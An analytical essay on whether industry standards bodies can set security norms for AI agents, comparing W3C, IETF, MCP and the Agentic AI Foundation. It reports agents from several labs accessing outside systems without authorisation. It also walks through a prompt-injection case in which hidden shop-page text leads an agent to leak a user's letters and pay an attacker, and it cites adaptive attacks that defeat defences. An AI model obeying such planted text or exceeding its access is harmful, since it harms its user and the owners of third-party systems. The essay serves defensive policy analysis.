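# Whether industry standards bodies can set security norms for AI agents

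## AI agents, security norms and the bodies that write standards

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Some agents write and run code, others browse the open web, and others sort mail or place orders for their users. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives much the same working description.

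A security norm for agents is a shared rule on how developers must build, restrict, test or report on them, so that agents are hard for attackers to misuse and do not take unauthorised actions. The companies that build agents compete with one another and may prefer to write such rules themselves. It is an open question whether an industry standards body could set common rules despite this. The usual model for such a body is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the membership organisation that publishes web standards.

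An AI agent reads content that strangers wrote, holds its user's credentials, and acts on systems that belong to someone else. A weakness in one developer's product can therefore harm people who never chose to use that product.

### One attack and four kinds of norm

Suppose a tenant asks her agent to find a replacement part for her boiler, pay for it and email the receipt to her landlord. The agent can browse the web, read and send email, and make payments. One of the shop pages it opens contains text that human visitors cannot see. This text lists two requirements for the order: sending copies of recent bank letters to an attacker's address and paying a deposit into the attacker's account.

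This is a prompt injection, in which text placed in content an agent reads makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Frontier Model Forum explains that it works when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The text of the shop page reaches the model alongside the tenant's request. If the model treats the hidden passage as part of that request, the agent searches the mailbox, sends the letters and pays the deposit. Every step uses valid credentials, so the bank and the mail provider receive what look like ordinary customer requests.

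The tenant loses money, anyone whose letters were in her mailbox loses some privacy, and the bank may have to refund the payment. If the agent keeps the passage in its memory, the damage can recur in later tasks. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The tenant's agent has all three and a payment account.

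A norm could interrupt the attack at several points, including the protocol, which is the common format toolmakers use to describe tools and agents use to call them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used. A protocol could require toolmakers to mark a payment tool as irreversible, so that any developer's agent can stop for confirmation before calling it. Protocols such as MCP already include controls that let a user allow a tool for a single task, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that their security depends on how carefully developers implement them.

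Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that whoever runs a malicious tool server can write descriptions that manipulate the model. It cites demonstrations in which the security firm Invariant Labs extracted login keys through desktop applications. Signed descriptions would help against such attacks, but they would not have protected the tenant, because none of the tools in that case were malicious.

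Norms on identity and delegation cover how an agent proves whom it acts for. At present, many users give agents their own passwords and keys. Members of the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, reported private equity firms whose AI assistants use partners' credentials to read deal documents, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In the logs, the software's actions then appear as a person's. The Foundation wants each agent to have its own credentials, with a verifiable link to the person behind it. It wants most of these credentials to expire within minutes, but its members have seen some in use that last four months. When one agent passes work to another, the second should receive narrower rights than the first. With such a system, the tenant's bank could see that an agent was paying on her behalf, with authority to buy a boiler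 part, and could refuse the deposit. The Foundation calls credential sharing the most pressing threat. That ranking deserves some caution because the Foundation develops identity standards and recommends one of its own, though it concedes that this standard does not address prompt injection.

Run-time limits, such as permissions, isolation from other systems, and logs, are designed for the fact that the model will sometimes fall for the trick. A developer could let the agent browse without any login, restrict outgoing mail to approved recipients, or hold every payment until the user confirms it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses the value of fixed controls outside the model's reasoning, which no text on a web page can override. One research design, CaMeL, converts the user's command into a restricted program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a shop page cannot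 silently take over the command. A simpler proposal is to forbid any agent from combining all the elements of the lethal trifecta. That would have protected the bank letters, but the agent could no longer have completed the whole errand by itself. Confirmation requests also fail to provide real oversight when users click through all of them. Logs do not prevent attacks, but the tenant and her bank can use them to work out what happened.

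The remaining norms cover how developers test agents before release and report incidents afterwards. A developer could run its agent against thousands of pages with planted instructions and publish how often the agent obeys. Two developers' figures might not be comparable today, because many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or test methods, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Incident reports would help prevent repeat attacks. If the developer of the tenant's agent told its rivals about the shop page, they could block it before their own users reached it. However, the report would embarrass the developer that made it, while the warning would benefit its rivals.

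The Forum treats agent security as a responsibility that developers share with toolmakers, deployers (the firms that offer an agent to users), outside websites and users themselves. As an association of developers, it has an obvious interest in spreading responsibility that widely, though the boiler case partly supports its view. The developer trains the model, but only the bank can check the credentials presented to it.

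### Interoperability and minimum security

Common rules for agents come in two kinds, and companies have very different reasons to accept each. One kind is the interoperability standard, a specification that lets products from different makers work together. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of agent protocols with those of the internet, that agent protocols are standards of this kind. The benefit of adopting such a standard grows with the number of people who already have. A toolmaker who uses the common format reaches every agent that can read it, and a developer who rejects the format cuts its product off from those tools. Once enough others have adopted the standard, companies follow it mostly out of self-interest.

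A minimum-security standard sets the level of protection that every product must reach. Adopters bear a burden, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a rule might bar an agent that reads strangers' web pages from also forwarding its user's mail. Suppose, for illustration, that under this rule each user loses 10 units of convenience but avoids 4 units of expected losses, and everyone else avoids 20. The rule produces a net gain of 14, but a user who counts only her own gains and losses is 6 worse off with the safer agent, so a rival that ignores the rule has the more attractive product.

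Bucknall and colleagues describe a related collective-action problem, in which a secure protocol brings its adopter almost no benefit until everyone else adopts it too. Credentials for agents, for example, are of little use until banks check them, and banks have little reason to check them until agents carry them. An identity norm therefore starts out like an interoperability standard, because its value depends on how many others adopt it. A requirement that the credentials be narrow and short-lived, however, is a security floor. Even if one document contains both, rivals may adopt the credential format while leaving the restrictions switched off.

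A standards body's success with interoperability is weak evidence that it can deliver security. The internet's core protocols, TCP and IP, spread across the world with no way to verify the stated sender of a packet. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-replicating program that disabled over 6,000 computers, and engineers have been adding protection to the early protocols ever since. The parallel with agents is imperfect, because the designers of the early internet served a small community of academics who trusted one another. Agent developers know from the start that their products will meet hostile strangers, but knowing about the danger does not change who pays for the protection.

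### Who writes standards

A single company can write, publish and promote a specification, as Anthropic did with MCP in November 2024. If enough others adopt it, it becomes a de facto standard, meaning one established through use without a formal decision. The company that controls the text then has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, without anyone outside the company having granted that power.

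A consortium, such as the W3C, is a standards body that companies form and pay for without a government mandate. Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have official recognition, and national delegations take part in their work. Governments also act directly. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, which has so far produced a concept paper on agent identity and a public request for comments on agent security. An agency's guidance can be as voluntary as a consortium's, but a government can also pass laws and penalise firms that refuse to comply.

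Official backing does not guarantee that a standard will be used. In the 1980s, ISO and the ITU's predecessor developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP. The European Community and large vendors, including IBM, endorsed it. Its committees negotiated complete specifications before working products existed, and the results were so complex that manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. OSI effectively disappeared as a set of deployed protocols.

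### How the W3C works

Any organisation may join the W3C. Each member names one representative to an Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed work and finished standards. The current Process Document took effect on 18 August 2025. W3C (2025) listed the main changes, including a shorter path to a finished standard, new thresholds for some appeal votes and adjustments to how objections are handled. That list includes no changes to the basic rules on membership and consensus, which are set out in the previous edition, W3C (2023).

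Work at W3C begins with a charter, which fixes a group's scope and duration. Since 2025, a formal refinement phase has preceded the members' review of the charter, so that objections surface early. *Process 2025*, a talk to members (Daoust, 2025), described the problem this phase should fix, in which everyone agrees and then a late comment postpones everything. Once W3C approves the charter, a Working Group forms from members' representatives, staff and invited experts. It publishes drafts and must respond to substantive comments, including those from the public. A draft that the group considers complete becomes a Candidate Recommendation, which the Advisory Committee reviews. If the members support it, W3C publishes it as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard.

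Consensus in this process means that a substantial number of participants support a decision and nobody sustains an objection to it. Silence counts as abstention. If the group cannot reach consensus, the chair can record a decision despite dissent, provided that the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns. The group votes only as a last resort, and each organisation has one vote however many people it sends.

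A large company therefore has no veto, but it can cause delay. Anyone, member or not, may register a Formal Objection with reasons. Staff try to settle it, and if they fail, a W3C Council drawn from two standing oversight groups upholds or overrules it. Under the 2023 edition, staff had up to 90 days before they had to start forming a Council. The Council then had 45 days to convene and another 45 before its chair had to report a delay. That adds up to about six months for one contested point, a long time in a field changing this quickly. W3C describes Formal Objections as rare when its consensus process is working well. W3C also records a case in which a Council overruled an objection to the use of an ISO standard in its Digital Credentials specification.

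Before a draft can become a Recommendation, the group must show implementation experience. Staff consider whether products implement each feature, whether independent products work together, and whether anyone other than the draft's authors has built one. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, a trade-press report, confirms that the 2025 revision kept this condition. The condition suits interoperability, where two products either exchange data correctly or fail to. It is a weaker test for minimum security requirements, because two agents can implement the same safeguard correctly and both fall to a new form of injection. W3C partly makes up for this by having separate groups review drafts for security and other general concerns. The condition also means that a rule no developer has been willing to implement will not normally become a standard.

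Patents could give one company control over a standard that others wrote. To prevent this, W3C asks everyone who joins a Working Group to license the patents essential to its specification to anyone, without royalties, for the life of the patents. A participant may exclude particular patents by disclosing them, generally within 150 days of the first public draft. A company can also avoid the commitment by staying out of the group, even if it is a W3C member.

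W3C's *Antitrust and competition policy* (2024) describes the organization's standards, called Recommendations, as "voluntary to implement". W3C can suspend a participant for misconduct in its meetings, but it has no penalty for products that don't follow its standards. The policy permits participants to define best practices, benchmarks and tests, but forbids them to propose boycotts or to exclude anyone from a market. Rival developers could therefore write a test of resistance to prompt injection at W3C. Agreeing there to shut out agents that fail the test would probably breach the policy, so enforcement would have to come from outside W3C.

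The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the protocols the web runs on, has an even looser structure. It has no members, only individual participants, and governments play no formal role. Slides from ICANN (2015), the body that coordinates internet domain names, describe a process without formal votes, in which a working group's chair decides when there is "rough consensus", often by asking participants to hum. The IETF also relies on practical experience with running code. Bradner's slides for newcomers say that IETF specifications become standards only if people use them, so the IETF has no more power to compel adoption than the W3C.

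### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories accessed outside systems without authorisation. Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, was one of the organisations affected, in July. Another firm's agent can harm the operators of such systems whatever products they choose for themselves. Weeks earlier, on 3 June, the Frontier Model Forum had published a brief on its practices for agent security. The Forum described the practices as an "early but evolving foundation", and the brief did not oblige any developer to follow them.

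## The case for an open standards body like the W3C

The case for an open body is mostly about timing. Companies are already connecting agents to one another's systems through formats that still lack some security rules. Advocates expect these gaps to become harder to close as more people depend on the formats, so they want a body that no single company controls to write the missing rules soon.

None of the main advocates proposes copying the W3C. Bucknall and colleagues, whose comparison with the internet supplies most of the evidence, do not recommend a particular institution. The other advocates work within standards bodies with narrower remits and favour the kind of standard their own organisations produce.

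Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he writes that before a bank or shop can safely take an order from an agent, it needs proof of which agent is asking and who deployed it, and it needs to know what limits the customer set. It must also be able to trace every action back to that customer, who must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Shikiar thinks no company could provide this for every transaction, and that "no single company should try to".

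The OpenID Foundation made a similar case to NIST, starting from logins. It blames many agent risks on "failures of trust governance" rather than weak encryption. A short-lived credential is of little use to a bank that cannot tell whether to trust the issuer. Companies now often maintain lists of approved agents and register each partner's keys by hand. The foundation wants to replace this with a "trust fabric", in which an authority the bank already trusts would sign a statement about an agent's developer, and the developer would sign a statement listing the agent's keys and capabilities. The bank's software would follow the signatures back to the authority and refuse the request if any link failed. The bank and the developer would not need to have dealt with each other before.

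The Foundation wants NIST to point companies towards such standards. It opposes heavy regulation, arguing that burdensome rules drive people to insecure workarounds.

### From shared systems to early rules

Agents from different makers already have reason to deal with one another. The OpenID Foundation describes a customer's assistant that contacts a shop's service agent, which in turn contacts a delivery firm's agent. The delivery firm may see only a request from the shop's agent, with nothing to show that a customer is involved or what she authorised. An attacker who takes over the shop's agent can then place orders that look genuine. No developer can fix this alone, because the record of who authorised what has to stay intact as it passes through other companies' software. That is a good reason for common rules on protocols and identity, but a weaker one for common rules on run-time limits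 and testing, which a developer can adopt on its own.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that adding security after a protocol has spread is slow and costly. Engineers must upgrade systems without interrupting service, and they often have to keep supporting the old version, which attackers can exploit. MCP ran into a mild form of this problem in November 2025, when its maintainers changed how agents register with tool servers but kept the old method as a fallback. Adding security late also worsens the collective-action problem among adopters, because customers used to an insecure product resist paying for protection, even if they would have paid the same price had no insecure version existed.

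Agent protocols are spreading much faster than the internet did, which leaves less time before those costs set in. Bucknall and colleagues cite a February 2026 count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. MCP had been out for about 15 months by then, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. The comparison probably overstates how entrenched MCP is, because one developer can publish an MCP server, whereas a host on the early internet was a whole computer, usually run by an institution. Still, changing how all MCP servers behave would mean changing tens of thousands of them.

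On this view, rivals should agree on security before the formats settle. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security standards group at the ITU, also thinks the time is right. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he complains that there is "absolutely no model" for securing agents in an interoperable way. He compares the scale of the work to that of OSI, which is an awkward precedent because OSI lost out to TCP/IP.

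### How long the internet took to add security

The encryption of the web is the best-documented test of the claim about late security. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone on the path between a reader and a website can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the same traffic and uses certificates to confirm the site's identity. The browser company Netscape designed the encryption layer. The IETF later took it over and published HTTPS in 2000. For years, sites used HTTPS mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it.

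*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues at Google, Cisco and Mozilla, combined browsing data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of web servers. In February 2017, half of the top websites still used HTTP by default, meaning they did not redirect visitors from the unencrypted address to the encrypted one. Most servers for smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

Most desktop browsing already ran over HTTPS, so the web looked more secure when measured by page visits than by sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), a study from Google and UC San Diego, attributes the encrypted majority of page visits to a minority of popular sites. The percentage also depends on how visits are counted. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who open the same nine unencrypted results from an encrypted search page. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads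 are encrypted. The other uses the back button to return to the search page each time, so 50% of his are encrypted. Half the top sites were still insecure 17 years after the specification, but that figure doesn't measure the typical person's exposure.

The number of top websites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. Later in 2017, Google's *Say "yes" to HTTPS* reported that 71 of the top 100 sites did so, up from 37 a year before.

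Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes for the spread of HTTPS. First, Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority, began issuing free certificates through an automated process. Site owners previously had to pay a fee and complete a notoriously difficult set-up. Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Second, browser makers started warning users about unencrypted pages, beginning in early 2017 with pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Third, the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

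It is hard to say how much each change contributed. The security researcher Scott Helme found that HTTPS use had grown by about 1% every four months before Let's Encrypt and by about 1% a month afterwards, and he credits the lower barrier to entry. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of free certificates from that of other changes in the same period, such as the slight advantage Google had begun to give encrypted sites in search results. Felt and colleagues list these efforts without testing which of them worked. The doubling among top sites was over by the time the browser warnings began, so the warnings are unlikely to explain it unless site owners acted on advance notice.

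Three other upgrades were slower still:

- DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, so that an attacker cannot silently send visitors elsewhere. The IETF published it in 2005, and adoption remains in single digits as a percentage.
- RPKI lets network operators check who is entitled to announce a route for internet traffic. It has only recently reached 50% coverage.
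- IPv6, the successor to the internet's current addressing system, dates from 1998 and serves about half of users. Its main purpose was to supply more addresses, so it is better evidence about the difficulty of migration than about security.

In all of these cases, the technology worked but adoption still took decades. However, Bucknall and colleagues chose them to illustrate a pattern, and a fair test would include upgrades that went well. Shikiar gives the example of passkeys, an open standard that companies have added to billions of accounts long after passwords became universal. He has a stake in that example, and an account that offers a passkey may still accept a password. Even so, it suggests that security added late can spread faster than DNSSEC has.

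The history of web encryption weakens the case that an open body is the remedy. The IETF is about as open as such bodies get, yet it published the first HTTP standard in 1996 without encryption, after the protocol had already spread in draft form. Four years later it had a sound specification for HTTPS, but most of the web ignored it. A certificate authority, the browser makers and a government later brought HTTPS into wide use. The IETF's specification was necessary, because nobody can mandate or automate a protocol that doesn't exist, but it was far from sufficient.

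Shikiar's own precedents have the same feature. Magnetic-stripe cards had no security for individual transactions, and US fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014. Shikiar says the industry then forced the move to chip cards, years after other countries. The OpenID Foundation's precedents for a trust fabric include the security system for cable modems. Manufacturers and operators issue certificates for the devices, each modem checks its software for a valid signature before running it, and operators can revoke keys across a whole fleet. This works for hundreds of millions of devices. However, a cable operator can refuse network access to anyone who doesn't follow its rules. It isn't clear who would have that power when one company's agent calls another's.

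### What an early body could usefully write

Acting early is also risky if nobody knows the right answer yet. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that many agent security problems have no robust technical solution, and that the models inside agents change within months, which changes the weaknesses a protocol has to address. Sarah Cecchetti, who chairs the group behind the OpenID Foundation's submission, made a related point in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026): "Implementations differ wildly because this technology is so nascent." She meant this as a reason for experts to come together, but it is also a reason to be wary of setting rules too soon.

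The objection is much stronger for prompt injection than for identity. Engineers have long experience with OAuth, the protocol that lets one application use part of a person's account on another without learning the password. Shikiar treats it as proof that limited, revocable permission can work at internet scale, and the OpenID Foundation thinks the remaining identity problems are solvable. A standard for making models ignore hidden instructions would have nothing comparable to build on.

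Frequent model updates also weaken one of the stronger claims in the case, which is that policymakers should treat the internet's difficulties as a lower bound for what agents will face. Bucknall and colleagues, who make this claim, note that some security advances could come through updates to the agents themselves, a route that the old internet protocols did not have. They show that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, but not that MCP already has one, and they suggest measuring it as future work.

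Their practical suggestions closely follow the history of HTTPS. Protocol developers or third parties could scan and certify tool servers automatically and for free, as Let's Encrypt did with certificates. The official MCP development kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certified servers for critical work. A standards body need not do any of this itself, but each measure depends on someone having defined what a certified server is. Companies would have more reason to trust a definition that did not come from a competitor.

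### Who holds the seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

A body that calls itself neutral already exists. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects. Anthropic founded the AAIF with OpenAI, Google and other companies, and donated MCP to it in December 2025. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), the AAIF had 247 member organisations by August.

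Those members have unequal rights. Eight companies hold platinum membership: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter caps the tier at eight, and the same eight have filled it since the launch. Each appoints one person to the Governing Board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members have none.

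Bucknall and colleagues compared this charter with those of two other Linux Foundation funds, neither of which caps its platinum tier. One is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The other is the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a popular machine-learning library.

| Board seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
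|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, with at most eight members | One each | One each |
| Gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies and two elected programmers | One for associate members and one from the technical council |

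In February 2026, David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the AAIF's board, named 18 new gold members. The CNCF's formula would give 18 gold members three board seats and the PyTorch Foundation's would give them six, but the AAIF's gold members share one. JPMorgan Chase, one of the 18, has to decide as a bank whether to trust the agents that reach its systems, and it shares that seat with Huawei, Lenovo, American Express and the rest. The AAIF also has no equivalent of the CNCF's separate advisory board for organisations that use CNCF software but do not sell it.

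The eight platinum companies also appoint the whole Technical Committee, which oversees the foundation's technical direction. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, a higher cap or the admission of new projects, because they are platinum members that contributed projects at the launch.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists platinum membership at $350,000 but marks it as unavailable, so an outsider cannot buy into the top tier. Gold membership costs $200,000. On an earlier AAIF price list, silver membership costs $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount, for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. When the AAIF launched, a participant on a W3C mailing list wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), replying in *Agentic AI Foundation*, pointed out that the W3C also charges fees. However, every W3C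 member gets one vote.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own hierarchy inside the foundation. Under its governance rules, individuals hold the positions and companies have no reserved seats. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who decide on changes to the specification. The contributor rules say the lead role is "held for life", and when one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses a successor. In April 2026 the project announced that Den Delimarsky of Anthropic would join David Soria Parra, also of Anthropic, as a lead maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clare Liguori of AWS joined the core maintainers at the same time. All of MCP's leaders currently work for the eight platinum companies, and three of these leaders also sit on the AAIF's Technical Committee, one as its chair.

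Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, so they control whether an amendment goes to a vote. Two thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must also approve it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the two maintainers' power when they conclude that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with them. By contrast, active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with powers much like those at MCP, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

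Nalley (2026) gives the foundation's side in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The Technical Committee records its meetings, and anyone may watch them. The AAIF has seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and another on security and privacy, and members of every tier can take part. He credits the neutral setting with a feature that OpenAI and Anthropic built together, which lets tools show dashboards and forms inside a conversation in either company's product. The two rivals did reach an agreement, but it concerns interoperability, where both had something to gain. The working groups on security can only make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, where the platinum companies hold all the seats but one.

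Not all observers share this suspicion. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) value the AAIF for bringing protocol governance into a neutral setting early. All but one of them work for Microsoft, a platinum member of the AAIF, so they are close to the organisation. They also concede that a protocol can easily standardise access to tools but not trust in them, and that businesses must still rely on their own isolation, audits and approvals.

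Supporters of the present structure can argue that a fast-growing project needs a few people in firm control, who will relax that control later, but Bucknall and colleagues found no time limit on any of the arrangements except the three-year veto period. Supporters can also point out that MCP is open source, so dissatisfied contributors can copy the code and start a rival. That freedom is of little use when the companies most able to back a rival already support MCP, and it does not help people who never contributed code but whose accounts and servers the agents reach.

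### The IETF's safeguards and its critics

Each year the IETF draws ten volunteers at random from its eligible participants to form a Nominating Committee. People can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. The committee appoints leaders across the organisation, including the members of the group that approves standards, mostly for two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a second committee chosen in the same way can remove any of these leaders by a three-quarters majority. A large company can improve its odds in the draw by sending many engineers, but it has no seat of its own.

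Critics doubt that these rules make the IETF open in practice. Participants formally speak for themselves, but technology companies employ some of them to take part full-time, and people from a handful of companies wrote many key protocols. Some critics call this corporate capture. One analysis that Bucknall and colleagues cite found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Other critics say a confrontational working culture keeps non-profit organisations out.

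The authorship figures are less damning than they first appear, because other people wrote more than half of the drafts and uneven contributions are common in volunteer writing. An author also has to persuade a working group, whose chair must ensure that objections are answered. The charge of capture is harder to dismiss, since a company that pays ten people to attend every meeting will shape the result whatever the rules are. A W3C-style body would face the same problem, because the one-vote rule gives members equal votes but not equal time to spend on drafts.

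Bucknall and colleagues reply that they do not want anyone to reproduce the IETF, whose participants they describe as a small and unrepresentative group of technical specialists who run infrastructure for billions of people. They argue that MCP contributors, unlike ordinary IETF participants, have no way to remove leaders who serve them badly. They can make much the same point by comparing the AAIF with the CNCF and the PyTorch Foundation, which operate under the same parent but share power more widely.

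A more open AAIF would not necessarily produce safer agents. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse MCP's leaders of abusing their position, and they grant that concentrated control might help security, because a few people can impose a protection that a large group would argue over for years. Delimarsky is a plausible example, since he co-wrote MCP's authorisation rules, co-leads its security group and, as a lead maintainer, can now veto a careless change. But a lead maintainer could also refuse a safeguard that was inconvenient for his employer, and no one outside the project could remove him for it.

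## The case for developers setting their own norms

The companies that build AI agents mostly agree that common standards would help, but unlike advocates of an open standards body, they want to write the first version themselves. They want to work out the rules in their own products, publish what works, and leave committees and governments to ratify it afterwards.

Anthropic (2026) set out this view most fully in its March response to NIST's request for comments on agent security. It calls industry-led open standards the fastest way to spread security practices, and names the AAIF as a body that can produce credible standards without the delays of a traditional standards organisation. It would like government officials to advise or observe such bodies, measure how secure agents are, and circulate good practice, but not to prescribe designs. Anthropic wrote MCP and holds one of the eight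 top seats at the AAIF, so it already has a large say in the arrangement it recommends. That is a reason to check its arguments against MCP's record, but not to dismiss them.

### Speed, knowledge and the market

Anthropic's main evidence on speed is MCP, which it says went from release to donation at "a pace no formal standards process could match". Anthropic puts the interval at less than a year, though it was slightly more. OpenAI, a direct rival, began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025, four months after the release. The W3C can take longer than that to settle one formal objection. But MCP is an interoperability standard, which OpenAI had a selfish reason to adopt, so it is weak evidence of how quickly rivals would adopt a restriction.

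The argument from knowledge is more specific to security. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the "harness" (the software that runs the model step by step and passes its requests to tools), and the environment they run in. A model that falls for an injection does little damage in a sealed environment but can do a great deal if it has access to stored passwords. Anthropic thinks outsiders can write standard tests for models and attack detectors, but will struggle with controls in the product itself, because those depend on who uses the product and for what.

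Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and also interrupt the agent more often. One might expect the opposite on both counts. A committee that required approval of every action would have misjudged how experienced users supervise the agent. But Anthropic also says that no single company's users are representative, and it asks other developers to publish similar data. If each company has only part of the evidence, they need somewhere to combine it, and a standards body is one candidate.

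Michael Brown of OpenAI made a related argument at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that industries that will use agents, such as car manufacturing, need to be "front and center" because they know what their customers need. He left the role of the AI laboratories open. By his reasoning, a bank or hospital has at least as good a claim to write the rules as an AI developer.

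Developers also expect competition to improve security. Large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they give agents sensitive work, and Anthropic says developers are building protections to win that business. Anthropic first released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering it to all paying users. At the summit, Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, compared security ratings for agents to crash-test results, which let buyers choose a car that suits them.

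Crash tests work because everyone runs them the same way and, as Sellitto noted, third parties often do the testing. Agents have no equivalent test. Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved, so a developer that spends heavily on security can't easily prove it to customers. It also wrote in the same document that the market for agent tools currently rewards "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both descriptions of the market may be accurate. A hospital's purchasing department asks hard questions about security, while a hobbyist who publishes a tool server may never have to answer any, even though the hospital's agent may end up using the hobbyist's tool.

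The other comparisons on the panel were less helpful. Speakers mentioned traffic lights, electrical plugs and the shade of red used for brake lights, which manufacturers agreed on with help from NIST. Hardly anyone loses by making brake lights the agreed red, whereas a minimum security requirement usually makes an agent less convenient.

Developers' commercial interests can also affect the content of a norm. Anthropic wants agents to identify themselves to websites, but it opposes identity standards that would make it easier for network intermediaries to block agents or charge them by default. It argues that such standards would give honest developers a reason to disguise their agents, while dishonest developers' agents got through. This is a real problem for any identity rule, but Anthropic also sells agents that need access to websites, and some website owners might want intermediaries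 to block them. If only developers wrote the norm, they would probably settle that question in their own favour.

### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

The best historical precedent for developers setting their own norms is the victory of TCP/IP over OSI, a rival designed by committee. Bucknall and colleagues trace TCP/IP to ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. An informal group of graduate students wrote ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers. That protocol could not handle the radio and satellite networks that came later, so engineers replaced it with TCP and IP. The specifications for both appeared in September 1981, and ARPANET switched over on 1 January 1983.

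The engineers who later formed the IETF expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, and they revised specifications after trying them out. One of them, David Clark, summed up their creed in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". OSI's committees wrote their specifications before implementing them, and much of the complexity that defeated manufacturers came from national delegations reconciling their competing interests on paper. The delegates had little working equipment from which to learn which provisions were unnecessary.

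OSI was also late. Universities and research laboratories were already using TCP/IP while the committees deliberated, and the growth of the web after 1993 made it practically impossible to displace. Official requirements to use OSI faded in the United States and Europe. It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to complexity and how much to lateness. If lateness was the main cause, the lesson is to start writing standards early, regardless of who writes them.

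MCP resembles TCP/IP in that working software came first and a formal home came later. The resemblance is weaker on the point developers most need, because TCP/IP was not the work of companies competing for customers. Public money paid for it, and users could not hold out because the old protocol was permanently disabled on ARPANET on the day of the switch. The IETF was also an open body, so the episode is evidence for testing over committee drafting, but not for private companies over open institutions.

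TCP/IP beat OSI without having better security, since it had no way to verify who had sent a packet. OSI's committees worked more slowly than TCP/IP's engineers, but one of the few parts of OSI to survive is X.509, a format for digital certificates that internet security still depends on.

### The state of defences against prompt injection

Developers have a stronger argument when they warn against fixing a rule before anyone has a good defence. Prompt injection illustrates the risk. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early researchers tested agents against fixed sets of planted instructions. By mid-2025 these attacks no longer worked on the leading models. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve popular defences with attacks that adapt to each defence, and raised the success rate from almost zero to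 over 90%. If in the summer of 2025 a standards body had required one of those defences, or a pass on the fixed tests, it would have certified agents as secure just before researchers showed that they were not.

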